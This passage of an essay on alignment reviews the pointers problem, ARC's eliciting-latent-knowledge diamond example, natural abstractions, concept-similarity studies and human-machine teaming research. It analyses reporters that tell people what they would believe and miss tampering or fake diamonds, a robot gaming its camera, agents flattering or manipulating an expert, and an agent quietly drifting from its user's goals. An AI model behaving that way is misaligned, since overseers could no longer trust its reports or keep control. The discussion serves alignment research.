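The juice example also supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. An adult who understands the child's mistake can pour the juice into two identical glasses, and both of them will be satisfied. She has to know how the child thinks, but the child doesn't need the concept of volume. A machine could perhaps serve people in the same one-sided way. But people would then be in the child's position, unable to check whether the machine had divided things fairly.

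### Valuing things that nobody can observe

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a more basic difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of what people care about consists of latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. Someone who wants her sister to be happy sees only smiles and messages and infers the happiness from them, but she wants the happiness itself, not just a convincing smile.

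Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses whatever she expects to be best. Two quantities then come apart:

what she values = u(the true state of the things in her model)

what guides her choices = her expectation of u, given what she has observed

Here u is a function that scores how good a state of affairs is. A machine that learns from her choices observes only the effects of the second quantity. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. She gives low ranks to other worlds where she sees mass graves in news photographs. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

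Asking a person to rank the AI's actions would help only if she could foresee their results. Some actions might not fit into her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's. We also can't infer from her choices how much she values things they never affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet.

One remedy is for the AI to base its decisions on the things she values rather than on her estimates of them, but those things are defined in her model of the world, which may be wrong. If she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what she wants. Wentworth presents this as a dilemma, because an AI that uses her model will make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model may find that her values no longer refer to anything.

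The pointers problem is to specify which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. It won't always have a solution. Suppose someone who leaves out food for her grandmother's ghost decides that ghosts don't exist. She might stop, or she might carry on in her grandmother's memory. Translating her concepts into the machine's wouldn't determine which, because that depends on how she would want to revise her values.

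Real people are also messier than Wentworth's ideal reasoner. If they build many of their mental models when they need them, as the maze experiments suggest, there may be no fixed list of variables to translate.

### The diamond and the two reporters

The pointers problem is hard to test because it covers everything a person might value. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report written at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) reduce it to the single factual question of whether a diamond is still in its vault. ARC summarises the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

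In their example, an AI system guards the diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search program finds actions that lead to a video people would approve of, and the system carries them out.

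Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look just as good, as happened with the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. But the predictor could forecast the video correctly only by taking the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

Developers could try to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as clumsy thefts in full view, and hope it also answers honestly when people can't tell.

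To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead record what is at each point in space.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's position among the predictor's coordinates and converts it into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

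| What happens to the diamond | Can people label it for training? | Direct translator: is it still there? | Human simulator: is it still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a fake that nobody can spot | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which is missing from the training data, so they earn the same score and training doesn't favor the honest one. Asking the reporter whether it is honest wouldn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking a language model this question, and the model says yes because that is the answer the questioner is most likely to believe.

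Human mistakes make this problem worse. If the people labelling 1,000 videos get one wrong, a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator matches only 999, so training favours the simulator.

### How a better model of people can make things worse

Developers could try to include harder cases, for example by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video by what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

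But a reporter with a more thorough model of human reasoning could check all 100 weaknesses, as an ideally careful person would. It would catch the operator's trick and again do as well as the direct translator. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Improving the reporter's model of how people think would therefore remove the evidence against it without making it honest.

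An explicit model of people's beliefs can help an AI system discount mistaken praise, as Lang and Forré propose, but it is dangerous if the system uses it to decide what to tell people. Lang and Forré's method also needs a separate, accurate reading of what happened, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee one.

Educating the people who write the labels might not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned. They object that this could take far more computation than training the predictor did, just as a system that can explain why a protein folds a certain way may take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. They also consider searching directly for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best. But that model might have no variable for "diamond", and people would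 then again have to work out how it relates to the things they care about.

Another approach is to add training penalties for features the human simulator is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues found that training could still produce the human simulator under each penalty they considered.

| What training penalises | Why this should count against the human simulator | How the simulator could still win |
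|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of a person | A huge predictor makes direct translation even more complex |
| Computing time | It has to reason through that whole model to answer one question | The reasoning is cheap if the training cases are easy |
| Using the last stages of the predictor's calculation | It needs the finished video | It can sometimes tell early on what people will believe |
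| Working with many different predictors | It needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | It can recognise one predictor and give nonsense answers for the rest |
| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | It reports tampering only when a person would notice | It can learn to give answers that pass the consistency checks |

The third penalty fails when a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged it, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though he may still take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by reporting what people will think.

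These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. They found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution covering even the worst case exists.

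### The case that concepts converge

Translation would be much easier if people and machines learned the same concepts, and under the natural abstraction hypothesis they largely will. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", so a short summary of a system usually contains everything that matters to things far away from it. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use.

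A tank of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone who wants to know whether the tank will burst needs little more than the pressure. Any learner with limited memory therefore has reason to track the pressure and ignore individual molecules. Similarly, Wentworth expects even an alien with a radically different model of the world to notice trees, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

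*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions that guarantee translation is possible between two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. The bias of a coin meets these conditions for two long series of flips. Once someone knows the bias, the first series tells her nothing more about the second, and she can estimate the bias accurately from either series alone. A variable that connects the parts of the world in this way and can be recovered from each part is called a natural latent. If one agent represents the bias as a 70% chance of heads and another as odds of 7 to 3, each can convert the other's number into its own.

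The theorem is narrower than the hypothesis. A predictor much better than people at forecasting will not make the same predictions, so the guarantee applies at most to the parts of the world that both predict equally well. The agents still have to discover which words refer to which variables. Diamonds and trees are good candidates for natural latents, but it is much less clear that "fair" or "dignified" is one.

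*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues, more optimistically, that if researchers could read an AI's model of the world, they could find the human concepts in it and point the AI at them, which would solve both the pointers problem and the problem of the two reporters. It argues that this world model should be readable because a capable AI's planning and other processes would all use the same concepts, and so would need them in a consistent format. But it also reports evidence against this from the language models of its time. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

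The diamond example is closer to the convergence argument than it seems. *core assumptions of elk* points out that the example already assumes the diamond is a natural abstraction for both the person and the predictor. If the predictor had nothing corresponding to a diamond, no honest reporter could exist.

However, convergence alone doesn't make the reporter honest. A predictor that understands people well will also represent what they believe about the diamond, and that belief may be as natural a concept as the diamond's location. Training on human answers could attach the word "diamond" to either one. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme, also separates the question of whether minds converge from the programme's relevance to alignment.

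### Measuring how similar the concepts are

Researchers can test part of the hypothesis by comparing how people and machines judge similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a teapot, and picks the one that fits least well. A neural network represents each object as a long list of numbers, so researchers can calculate which object is furthest from the other two and count how often this matches people's choices. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

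In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths used human similarity judgements to test whether computer vision models that resemble people more closely are better at few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples. Across 491 models, the relationship was U-shaped. The most and least similar models did well, and those in the middle did worst. Highly similar models were also more robust to misleading images and to changes in the type of image. The researchers concluded that resembling people is often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary.

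This result counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a model can learn efficiently while organising images very differently from people, the pressure to perform well won't always produce human concepts. But the result concerns image models and similarity between pictures, so it is weak evidence about systems that model how the world works over time.

Studies of newer systems have found more resemblance. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text. The researchers summarised each system's choices with 66 dimensions, many of which had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or food. The objects also clustered much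 as they do in people's judgements. But the models tended to rely more on an object's category, and less on its appearance, than people did.

These models had learned from human writing, so they could have picked up human categories from it. The study shows that current AI systems have concepts a person can recognise, which is encouraging for translation. It can't show that a system would form the same concepts if it studied the world without people's descriptions.

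*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) tried to make vision models' representations more like people's. People sort things at several levels, grouping poodles with other dogs, dogs with other animals, and animals with other living things. Vision models did not capture all of these levels well. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to produce a much larger set of human-like judgements, and adjusted other vision models to fit them. The adjusted models agreed better with people, including on a new set of judgements at different levels. They also did better on several ordinary tasks and on unfamiliar images.

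So ordinary training had missed some of the structure in human concepts, and human data supplied it. The researchers needed people's judgements to recover that structure, but they did not need a theory of how people reach those judgements.

None of these measurements can establish that a machine uses a concept as people do because, as Rane and colleagues point out, similar representations don't guarantee similar use. A classifier might place wolves close to huskies, as people would, and still identify wolves by the snow in the background. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A model's judgments could match people's on nearly every comparison involving diamonds and differ only on excellent fakes.

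Tests that use human judgement as the standard have a further problem. A human simulator, which gives the answers people would give, would score perfectly on them. Such tests can show that a machine lacks a human concept, but not whether a machine that has the concept will use it to tell the truth.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

People can also learn concepts that only the machine has. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have copied its concepts from people.

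The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the patterns that were both teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of the program improved at choosing the right moves after training on examples of it, and new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

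This shows that people can learn something from inside a machine that no human had written down. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another program, so it is unclear how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules are the same for both sides and strong players can check an unfamiliar move by working through what follows. A grandmaster who has learned to find a move may still be unable to explain the idea behind it, and someone overseeing an AI system would often need that explanation as well as a good guess.

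### Who has to do the translating

The people whose values are at stake have to do some of this work themselves. Only they can say what they would want if they learned that one of their concepts, like the ghost, refers to nothing. They can also correct misunderstandings as they arise. For example, the commuter can tell the app that the lane by the motorway wasn't what she meant by quiet. Rane and colleagues emphasise that people adjust their concepts to one another during conversation, and want machines to do the same.

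When people can't see a machine's failure for themselves, developers have to supply cases in which somebody knows the truth and it differs from what people would believe. They can stage thefts or plant errors, but only of kinds that people can think up. For other kinds, they need some way to examine how the machine reaches its answers, because the answers alone won't show whether a report is honest or merely convincing.

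Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that an AI system needs an explicit model of the common ground it shares with a user, meaning their mutual understanding of the physical, social and mental worlds. He thinks software engineers should build this model from conventional software or symbolic rules because, in his view, nobody can have a workable theory of a neural network. He compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Such a program might pass 120 tests and fail the next one.

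This is a demanding version of the middle claim. Worden is right that passing tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, and the reporter has the same problem. But his remedy would require engineers to write down what people understand about one another. That seems hard, since even for the small mazes in Rane and colleagues' earlier study, researchers had to list by hand everything a walker might overlook. His view that no useful theory of neural networks is possible also seems too strong, because Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from one that helped grandmasters play better.

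The diamond example offers little support for the strong claim that alignment first requires a theory of how people model the world. People already know what it means for a diamond to be in a room, but developers lack a theory of the machine that would explain how to find the diamond in its calculations and make it report what it finds. Psychology can contribute more when the concept itself is unclear, as with a fair share of the juice, because developers then have to find out what people mean before they can look for the concept in a machine.

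## Whether shared mental models improve human-machine teams

Someone who asks whether a diamond is still in its vault needs only a truthful answer. People who work alongside a machine also need to predict what it will do next, and it may need to predict what they will do. Two people can carry a sofa down a staircase without discussing every step because they anticipate each other's moves. The one at the bottom expects the other to tilt the sofa at the corner, so she moves her hands beforehand.

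The argument for shared mental models is that partners coordinate by predicting each other, so each needs a usable model of the task and of the other partner. A team has a shared mental model when its members have sufficiently similar expectations about both. Lim and Klein (2006) describe the theory that members of such a team can anticipate one another's responses when time is short and they have little chance to talk.

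In a human-machine team, the person needs a model of the machine, and the machine may need a model of the person. Evidence that the team needs one of these models is not evidence that it needs the other. The middle and weak claims concern only what an AI system must represent about people.

### The evidence from human teams

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a combat flight simulator. Each student separately compared pairs of concepts, and an algorithm used the answers to measure how similar the two partners' mental models were. Partners with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Similarity seemed to improve performance entirely by improving how the partners worked together.

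But the researchers measured how similar the mental models were and did not manipulate that similarity. Two students who are good at flight simulators will probably picture the task similarly because they both picture it correctly. Their skill could then explain both the similarity and the performance.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, meaning how a team organises and distributes the knowledge it needs. Team cognition had strong positive relationships with teamwork, motivation and performance. It also helped to predict performance after they accounted for teamwork and motivation.

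*Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance between teams. Information sharing concerns what members tell one another, though, not how similar their mental models are.

Some of the 65 studies examined transactive memory rather than similarity. In transactive memory, team members know different things and also know who knows what. A surgeon, for example, doesn't need an anaesthetist's knowledge of drugs, but she does need to know that the anaesthetist has it. In the 2010 analysis, this distributed knowledge was more strongly related to performance than similar knowledge was. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) added newer studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, similar knowledge had the stronger relationship.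 Because the two analyses disagree, they are not a firm guide to how much knowledge a machine and a person should have in common.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect influence in both directions, because people who work well together come to think alike, and thinking alike then helps them work together. A team can also share a mental model that is inaccurate, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they misunderstood the state of the reactor.

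*Conditioning team cognition*, a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 7,778 observations, found that the relationship between shared thinking and performance varied with a team's composition and boundaries. Shared thinking mattered most in teams with few other supports, such as good leadership, structure or technology. This suggests that a clear division of labour or a well-designed display could partly replace a shared mental model in a human-machine team.

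Researchers have had trouble measuring any of this. In another 2010 paper, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus call measurement the "thorn in the side" of the field. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, add that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that a question can draw someone's attention to something they had not considered.

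Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. It is easier to measure than a mental model because a researcher can pause a simulation and quiz people about the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes team situation awareness, in which each member has the awareness their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, in which members agree about the things they all need to know. A pilot and a navigator need the same idea of where the plane is going, but the navigator can ignore most of the engine readings.

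### How often a human-machine team beats its best member

A human-machine team achieves complementarity when it does better than its best member would alone. This is a demanding standard, since a person may do much better with an AI system than without it and still do worse than the system by itself.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of people or AI alone (effect size −0.23, conventionally small). Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* notes that teams had more success at creating content than at making decisions.

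A team can do worse than its AI when the person overrides more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person reviewing its answers corrects 6 of its 10 mistakes but also changes 12 correct answers, leaving the team with 84 correct. To improve on the system, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it, which becomes harder as the system makes fewer mistakes.

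These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's. They also did not test whether better mental models would have helped. The teams may have failed because people misjudged the AI, or because they had little to add.

### What people know about the machine

People need to know when a machine they work with makes mistakes. In the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019), people repeatedly decided whether to accept a system's recommendation and then found out whether it was correct. They made better decisions when the system's mistakes followed a simple rule, and when it failed every time the rule applied, not just sometimes. A system's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how well people can use it.

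In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that making a system more accurate can make the team perform worse. For example, a clerk might use an AI system to read invoices. She has learned that it can't read handwriting, so she checks every handwritten invoice herself and accepts the rest. Then the developers release an update.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
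| Invoices it reads correctly, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Where it makes mistakes | 10 handwritten invoices | 5 invoices in foreign currencies |
| What the clerk checks | Handwritten invoices | Handwritten invoices |
| Invoices correct after her checks | 100 | 95 |

The system has improved, but the clerk's mental model of it is out of date. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

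compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Here the new version gets 85 of the old version's 90 successes right, so the score is about 94%. The researchers propose an extra training penalty for mistakes on cases the old version handled correctly. Developers can then give up a little accuracy to avoid surprising users. They need a record of those cases and have to assume that people learn to rely on the old version in them, but they don't need a psychological theory or a model of the particular clerk.

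Developers could instead try to improve people's models by having the machine explain its recommendations. In a 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and other colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, tested what happens when people receive an accurate description of the machine. They asked 80 people to decide where to put food and a generator in a city hit by a storm. Two AI agents, one for each resource, made suggestions that were good half the time. The agents also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into summary maps. The two agents' maps were always identical for half the participants, but could conflict for the other half because the agents processed the same information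 differently. Within each half, the researchers told some participants about the agents' inconsistencies and how these affected the maps, and told the others nothing.

People without the description made better decisions on average when the maps conflicted, but the description made no detectable difference when the maps agreed. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflicting maps made people without the description more vigilant, while those who had it started with an "illusion of understanding".

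People who had the description decided faster and looked up less information. They also reported less effort when the maps conflicted. They followed the agents' suggestions more often but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Narayanan and Feigh emphasise that people with the description improved over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 percentage points per task when the maps conflicted. People without it improved by about 0.6 points per task, which was not statistically significant. But the gap between the two rates is smaller than their combined uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that the description helped people learn faster, though a longer one might. The description was also narrow, covering the agents' errors but not their skills or habits of communication.

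When a machine is hard to understand in detail, Narayanan and Feigh suggest making it more predictable so that people need to know less about it.

People can also misjudge a machine after using it for some time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, and coding agents have since improved so much that the slowdown probably no longer holds. The misjudgement may well persist, because a person who uses a tool on a task never sees how long that task would have taken without it.

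### What the machine knows about people

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), which studied machines that infer what their human teammates believe. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* reports one of its experiments. Teams of three people had 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a collapsed office building simulated in Minecraft. They could leave numbered markers outside rooms for one another.

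The researchers gave two players a key in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant that there were victims, and secretly gave the third player a key with the meanings reversed. An AI agent called ToMCAT had to use what each player could see and which markers they put down to work out who had the reversed key.

The agent used Bayes' rule, like Pirolli's intelligence analyst. Suppose players follow their own key nine times out of ten. If player 3 sees a victim and puts down marker 1, the probability that she has the odd key rises from 33% to about 82%. The real calculation was more complicated. The players might have agreed on a common key, so the agent estimated the team's key as well as each player's. It also estimated whether a player had recently noticed a victim.

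Across 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it was right 41% of the time, while human observers were right 33% of the time, no better than chance. That difference is about one mission, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent or the observers are better.

ToMCAT failed when players hardly used the markers, or used them for something else, such as rooms full of rubble. It also treated every victim who appeared on a player's screen as noticed, although the maze experiments suggest that people overlook things in plain view when these don't matter to their plans. And the researchers had specified in advance that exactly one player had a different key. Like the joint model in Rane and colleagues' mazes, ToMCAT could identify a false belief only among the possibilities that people had specified for it.

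The experiment also did not test whether finding a false belief helps a team. ToMCAT only observed the players and never told them about the mix-up. They could talk to one another by voice, which the agent did not listen to, so one of them could have cleared it up by asking what marker 1 meant. According to the National Academies, it is an open question whether an AI system's awareness of its human teammate improves coordination at all.

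This question matters more for language-model assistants because they depend on what people tell them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked.

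Communication failed in both directions. People often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they didn't always take the right suggestion from its answer. A doctor expects patients to leave things out and asks about them. An assistant needs some grasp of what its user hasn't said to do the same. The study didn't test whether an assistant that asked better questions would close the gap. Its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

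Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the machine's side in *CollabLLM*. Ordinary preference training tends to reward the best immediate reply, which discourages a model from asking a question first. The researchers instead used a simulated user to continue each conversation, and rewarded replies that led to a good result later. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The assistant took account of its users without any component that explicitly listed their beliefs. This supports the weak claim more than the middle one, although satisfaction and speed are not the same as doing what people want.

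### Making sensemaking part of the training

Jain (2025) argues in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that human-machine teams fall short because developers train AI agents to give answers rather than to work out with an expert what is going on. Jain proposes that the agent and the expert build, criticise and revise a shared account of causes and goals.

He illustrates this with Lev, an imaginary AI agent that assists a physics teacher, Dr. Di. Her student Ty keeps making mistakes about Newton's third law, which says that when one object pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. An ordinary assistant would recommend a worksheet. Lev notices that Ty's diagrams are correct but her explanations are wrong, and suggests to Dr. Di that the problem may be language. After they test the idea together, Dr. Di decides to work on vocabulary instead of going over the diagrams again. Lev remembers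 this the next time a student draws the right diagram but gives the wrong explanation.

Jain sketches an objective for training such an agent:

objective = task reward − λ₁ × difference in world models − λ₂ × difference in goals

The two λs set how much each difference counts. If Lev blames Ty's diagrams and Dr. Di blames the wording, their world models differ. If Lev wants to raise test scores and Dr. Di wants Ty to understand the physics, their goals differ.

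An agent could score well on this objective by agreeing with everything the teacher believes. Suppose Dr. Di wrongly thinks Ty just needs more practice. Lev could get a task reward of 10 by pursuing the correct explanation, but would lose 3 points for disagreeing with her, leaving 7. If agreeing with her gets a task reward of 8 and no penalty, Lev scores higher by agreeing. Jain warns against this and wants the agent to keep its own hypotheses, present evidence against the teacher's view, and help her revise it when she is wrong. But the formula doesn't reward any of this, and he leaves it to future research to find measures that do.

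The agent could also reduce the difference by changing the expert's mind, since the penalty shrinks whichever of them changes their view. This is useful if the agent is right, but a mistaken agent would reduce the penalty just as much by talking her out of a correct belief. Jain lists the risk of manipulation among the questions his agenda must address.

The idea of shared mental models is also in tension with research on transactive memory. Lev is useful partly because it sees quiz results across all of Dr. Di's students, while she sees how they behave in class. They need a common account of Ty's problem, but neither needs to know everything the other knows. Jain allows for this, saying that the agent doesn't have to track the expert's whole world model or all her values, and that small models of what matters to the current task are more realistic. This concession counts against the strong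 claim, because a small model of one teacher's view of one student requires no general theory of how people model the world.

Jain prefers the small models to be explicit, so that Dr. Di can open a diagram of causes, see that Lev has recorded a language problem, and correct it. This is close to the middle claim. However, he accepts that a language model with a good enough prompt can imitate conversations like Lev's. He argues for more structure because an agent should do this reliably and remember the results from week to week.

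The proposal is a research agenda, and Jain reports no experiments. He does describe the kind of experiment the field needs, one that varies how closely a person's and an agent's models match and tests whether their performance changes. Such an experiment would address the main weakness of the correlational research on human teams. It would still require a way to measure the match, and Jain suggests comparing causal diagrams drawn by each side or testing whether each can predict how the other would answer a what-if question.

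### When the partner keeps changing

Jain assumes that a shared account will improve as both sides revise it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, question whether this holds for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act over many steps. Such a system can change its plan while carrying it out. Its developers may also change its model, tools or instructions between jobs, and its memory of the user may change how it behaves. The clerk reading invoices had to deal with one update, but the user of an AI agent may face similar changes all the time.

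Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updating can then make a disagreement worse. Suppose an agent is planning a conference for an organiser. It starts by booking a cheap venue outside town because she once asked it to save money. It then arranges coaches, an earlier finish and a shorter programme to suit the venue. She approves each change because it makes sense given the one before, and the agent treats each approval as a sign that she likes the plan. They agree throughout on what the plan is, but she never wanted a short conference outside town.

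The organiser also believes that she is in control, because she has seen and approved everything. Lou and colleagues call this oversight decoupling, where people understand the state of the task but have lost track of the policy driving it. They recommend points at which an agent must stop for approval, such as before it goes beyond the original task, makes an irreversible commitment, or delegates work to another system. A stop before the venue booking would have helped the organiser more than a detailed shared understanding of the coach timetable.

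This is a commentary, so it shows how shared awareness could fail, but not how often it does. Human colleagues also change plans and drift from what was agreed, but Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability restrain people in ways that don't yet apply to AI agents.

### Good teammates and aligned systems

The best-supported part of the teaming argument is that people work better with a machine when they know where it fails, although an accurate description of the machine did not improve decisions in Narayanan and Feigh's experiment. This part of the argument supports none of the three claims about alignment, because it concerns what people understand about machines. There is less evidence that a team improves when the machine has a model of the person. The clearest example, *CollabLLM*, learned from simulated conversations and used no explicit model of beliefs.

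Stronger evidence for the teaming argument wouldn't settle what alignment requires, because experiments on teams usually give everyone the same goal from the start. ASIST's players all wanted to save victims, and the agents in the storm experiment made errors in their maps and suggestions, not in their goals. Such experiments can show whether partners coordinate towards a goal, but not whether a machine would adopt people's goals or keep pursuing them when nobody is checking.

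Predicting people well helps an opponent as much as a partner. A poker player tries to work out what the others at the table believe so that she can take their money. A shared mental model can also help a team do harm, as when two burglars carry out a robbery. An AI agent could likewise work smoothly with its user while harming people outside the team or telling the user what she expects to hear.

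Conversely, a system might do exactly what its user wants, but in a way she can't follow or anticipate. She would waste time checking its work and sometimes undo it by accident, so they would make a poor team even though the system was aligned.

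## Machine partners trained with and without data on people

Experiments with cooperative games test most directly whether a machine has to model people to work well with them. Researchers train some artificial players with data on how people play and others without it, then pair both kinds with new human partners and compare the results.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as chess, where an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes it easier to win. But in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can make both players do worse.

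Many cooperative tasks also have several equally good conventions. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with a counter in the middle. They earn 10 points if they both walk around it in the same direction, and nothing if they go in opposite directions and block each other.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

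Two copies of an agent soon happen on one direction, score 10, and have no reason to try the other. With a partner who shares its convention, the agent will go on scoring 10. But suppose 60% of people go clockwise and 40% go anticlockwise:

average score of an agent that always goes clockwise = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

average score of an agent that always goes anticlockwise = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

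Self-play is equally likely to produce either agent, so it yields 5 points on average. With data on people, an agent would learn that clockwise is more common and score 6. But an agent that spent the first tenth of the game watching its partner, and then went the same way, would score about 9. It would need to know only that partners differ, not how many people prefer each direction.

### Practising with an imitation of people

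In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of this problem. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both receive the same 20 points for each soup. The test uses five kitchens that call for different kinds of coordination, and one is a ring like the one above.

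The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of them to train a neural network to imitate a human player. They then trained an agent to score well with this imitator as its partner. The imitator only predicted a person's next move from the state of the kitchen, with no explicit representation of what people believe or want. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents by self-play or in a population of three agents that learned together.

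Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitator scored significantly higher overall than either rival. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better rival in the other two. However, the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the player seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

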